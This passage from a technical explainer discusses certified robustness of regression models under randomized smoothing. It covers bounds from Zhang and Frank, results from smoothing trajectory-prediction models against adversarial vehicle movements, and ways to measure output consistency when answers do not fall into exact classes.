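If the attack is half as long as σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The guarantee is useful if the predictions are close together, and a few outliers do not affect it.

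A few extreme predictions can change a mean a great deal. If all one knows is that ages lie between 0 and 116, the same attack could shift the average by up to 23 years. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, get tighter limits by also measuring how much the predictions vary under noise. If their variance is C, the mean provably moves by less than a tolerance t for any attack shorter than

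R = σ√(ln(1 + t²/C))

With σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of six years and a tolerance of six years, R is about 0.42.

The limit improves further if one knows G, the steepness of the smoothed prediction at the input. The largest possible shift for an attack of length R is then

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G

If the prediction is locally flat (G = 0), the radius in the example grows from 0.42 to 0.54.

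Zhang and Frank tested a version that also uses the mean and the known range of the output. It had an average certified radius of 0.210 for predicting the rotation of handwritten digits within 10 degrees, compared with 0.120 for the best earlier method. For estimating ages within six years, its average was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for the earlier method, which certified nothing on 59 of 100 photographs.

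The statistical guarantee is weaker than for classification. The comparisons used a confidence level of 90%, whereas CERTIFY typically uses 99.9%. The confidence intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation. In a separate check at 95% confidence, an attack inside the certified radius exceeded the tolerance for two of 100 digits. The certificate applies to the exact mean, so an operator who averages only a few copies has to allow for sampling error in addition to the tolerance.

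### Predicting where a car will go

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applies mean smoothing to models that predict the path of another vehicle. The attacker drives that vehicle and tries to mislead the model by making small, physically possible changes to the vehicle's recent movements. The defence adds noise to the observed positions or to the control inputs behind them, such as acceleration, and averages the predictions for 20 noisy copies.

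They tested two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on simulated left turns and real recordings from German roundabouts. The table gives some of the roundabout results as the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths. Unless stated otherwise, they added noise only at prediction time.

| Model and noise | σ | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
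| Trajectron++, no noise | – | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, positions | 0.25 m | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, controls | 0.25 m | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++, controls | 1 m | 0.79 | 10.60 | 10.09 |
| Trajectron++, controls, also in training | 0.25 m | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, no noise | – | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, controls | 0.25 m | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, positions | 1 m | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.57 |

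The best setting reduced the error under a 0.25-metre attack by a factor of ten, but a bad one doubled it. Light noise usually worked better than heavy noise, and the best place to add it depended on the model. ADAPT with heavy position noise was almost unaffected by the attack, but only because its predictions were already more than three metres off. Schumann and colleagues say in their abstract that smoothing does not compromise accuracy when there is no attack. This holds for ADAPT with light control noise, but every smoothed version of Trajectron++ in the table had at least twice the model's ordinary error.

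The attack follows the gradient of the prediction error. An attack that averaged gradients over the noise, as EOT does, would be a stricter test. Averaging paths can also produce a prediction that makes no sense. If half of the copies predict that the car will enter the roundabout and half predict that it will wait, the mean path shows the car creeping halfway in.

### Measuring consistency without exact matches

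Safety verdicts and robot commands fall into fixed classes, so the disagreement rate, vote counts and limits from repeated queries apply unchanged. For free text, a tester can calculate the same disagreement rate only after a judge has decided which answers agree, and the judge's mistakes then count as inconsistency. If 2% of pairs of answers conflict, and the judge catches all of these but also reports a conflict in 5% of the pairs that agree, the measured rate will be 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. The tester therefore needs to check the judge against pairs that people have labelled, and to run it twice on the same pairs in case its verdicts vary.

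Two numerical outputs can be treated as agreeing if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, but this does not sort the outputs into classes. If two ages agree when they are at most five years apart, 30 agrees with 35 and 35 with 40, but 30 does not agree with 40. The formula that subtracts the squared probabilities from one therefore no longer applies. The tester can run the system in independent pairs and count the pairs whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If there are none, the 3/N limit applies, with N as the number of pairs. Grouping texts by similar meaning can cause the same problem, and comparing pairs avoids it there too.

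The standard deviation of repeated predictions can be calculated without setting a tolerance, but a user still has to decide how much variation is acceptable. For paths, it also matters where the predictions differ. Two predicted paths may be half a metre apart on average but three metres apart when the car reaches the roundabout.
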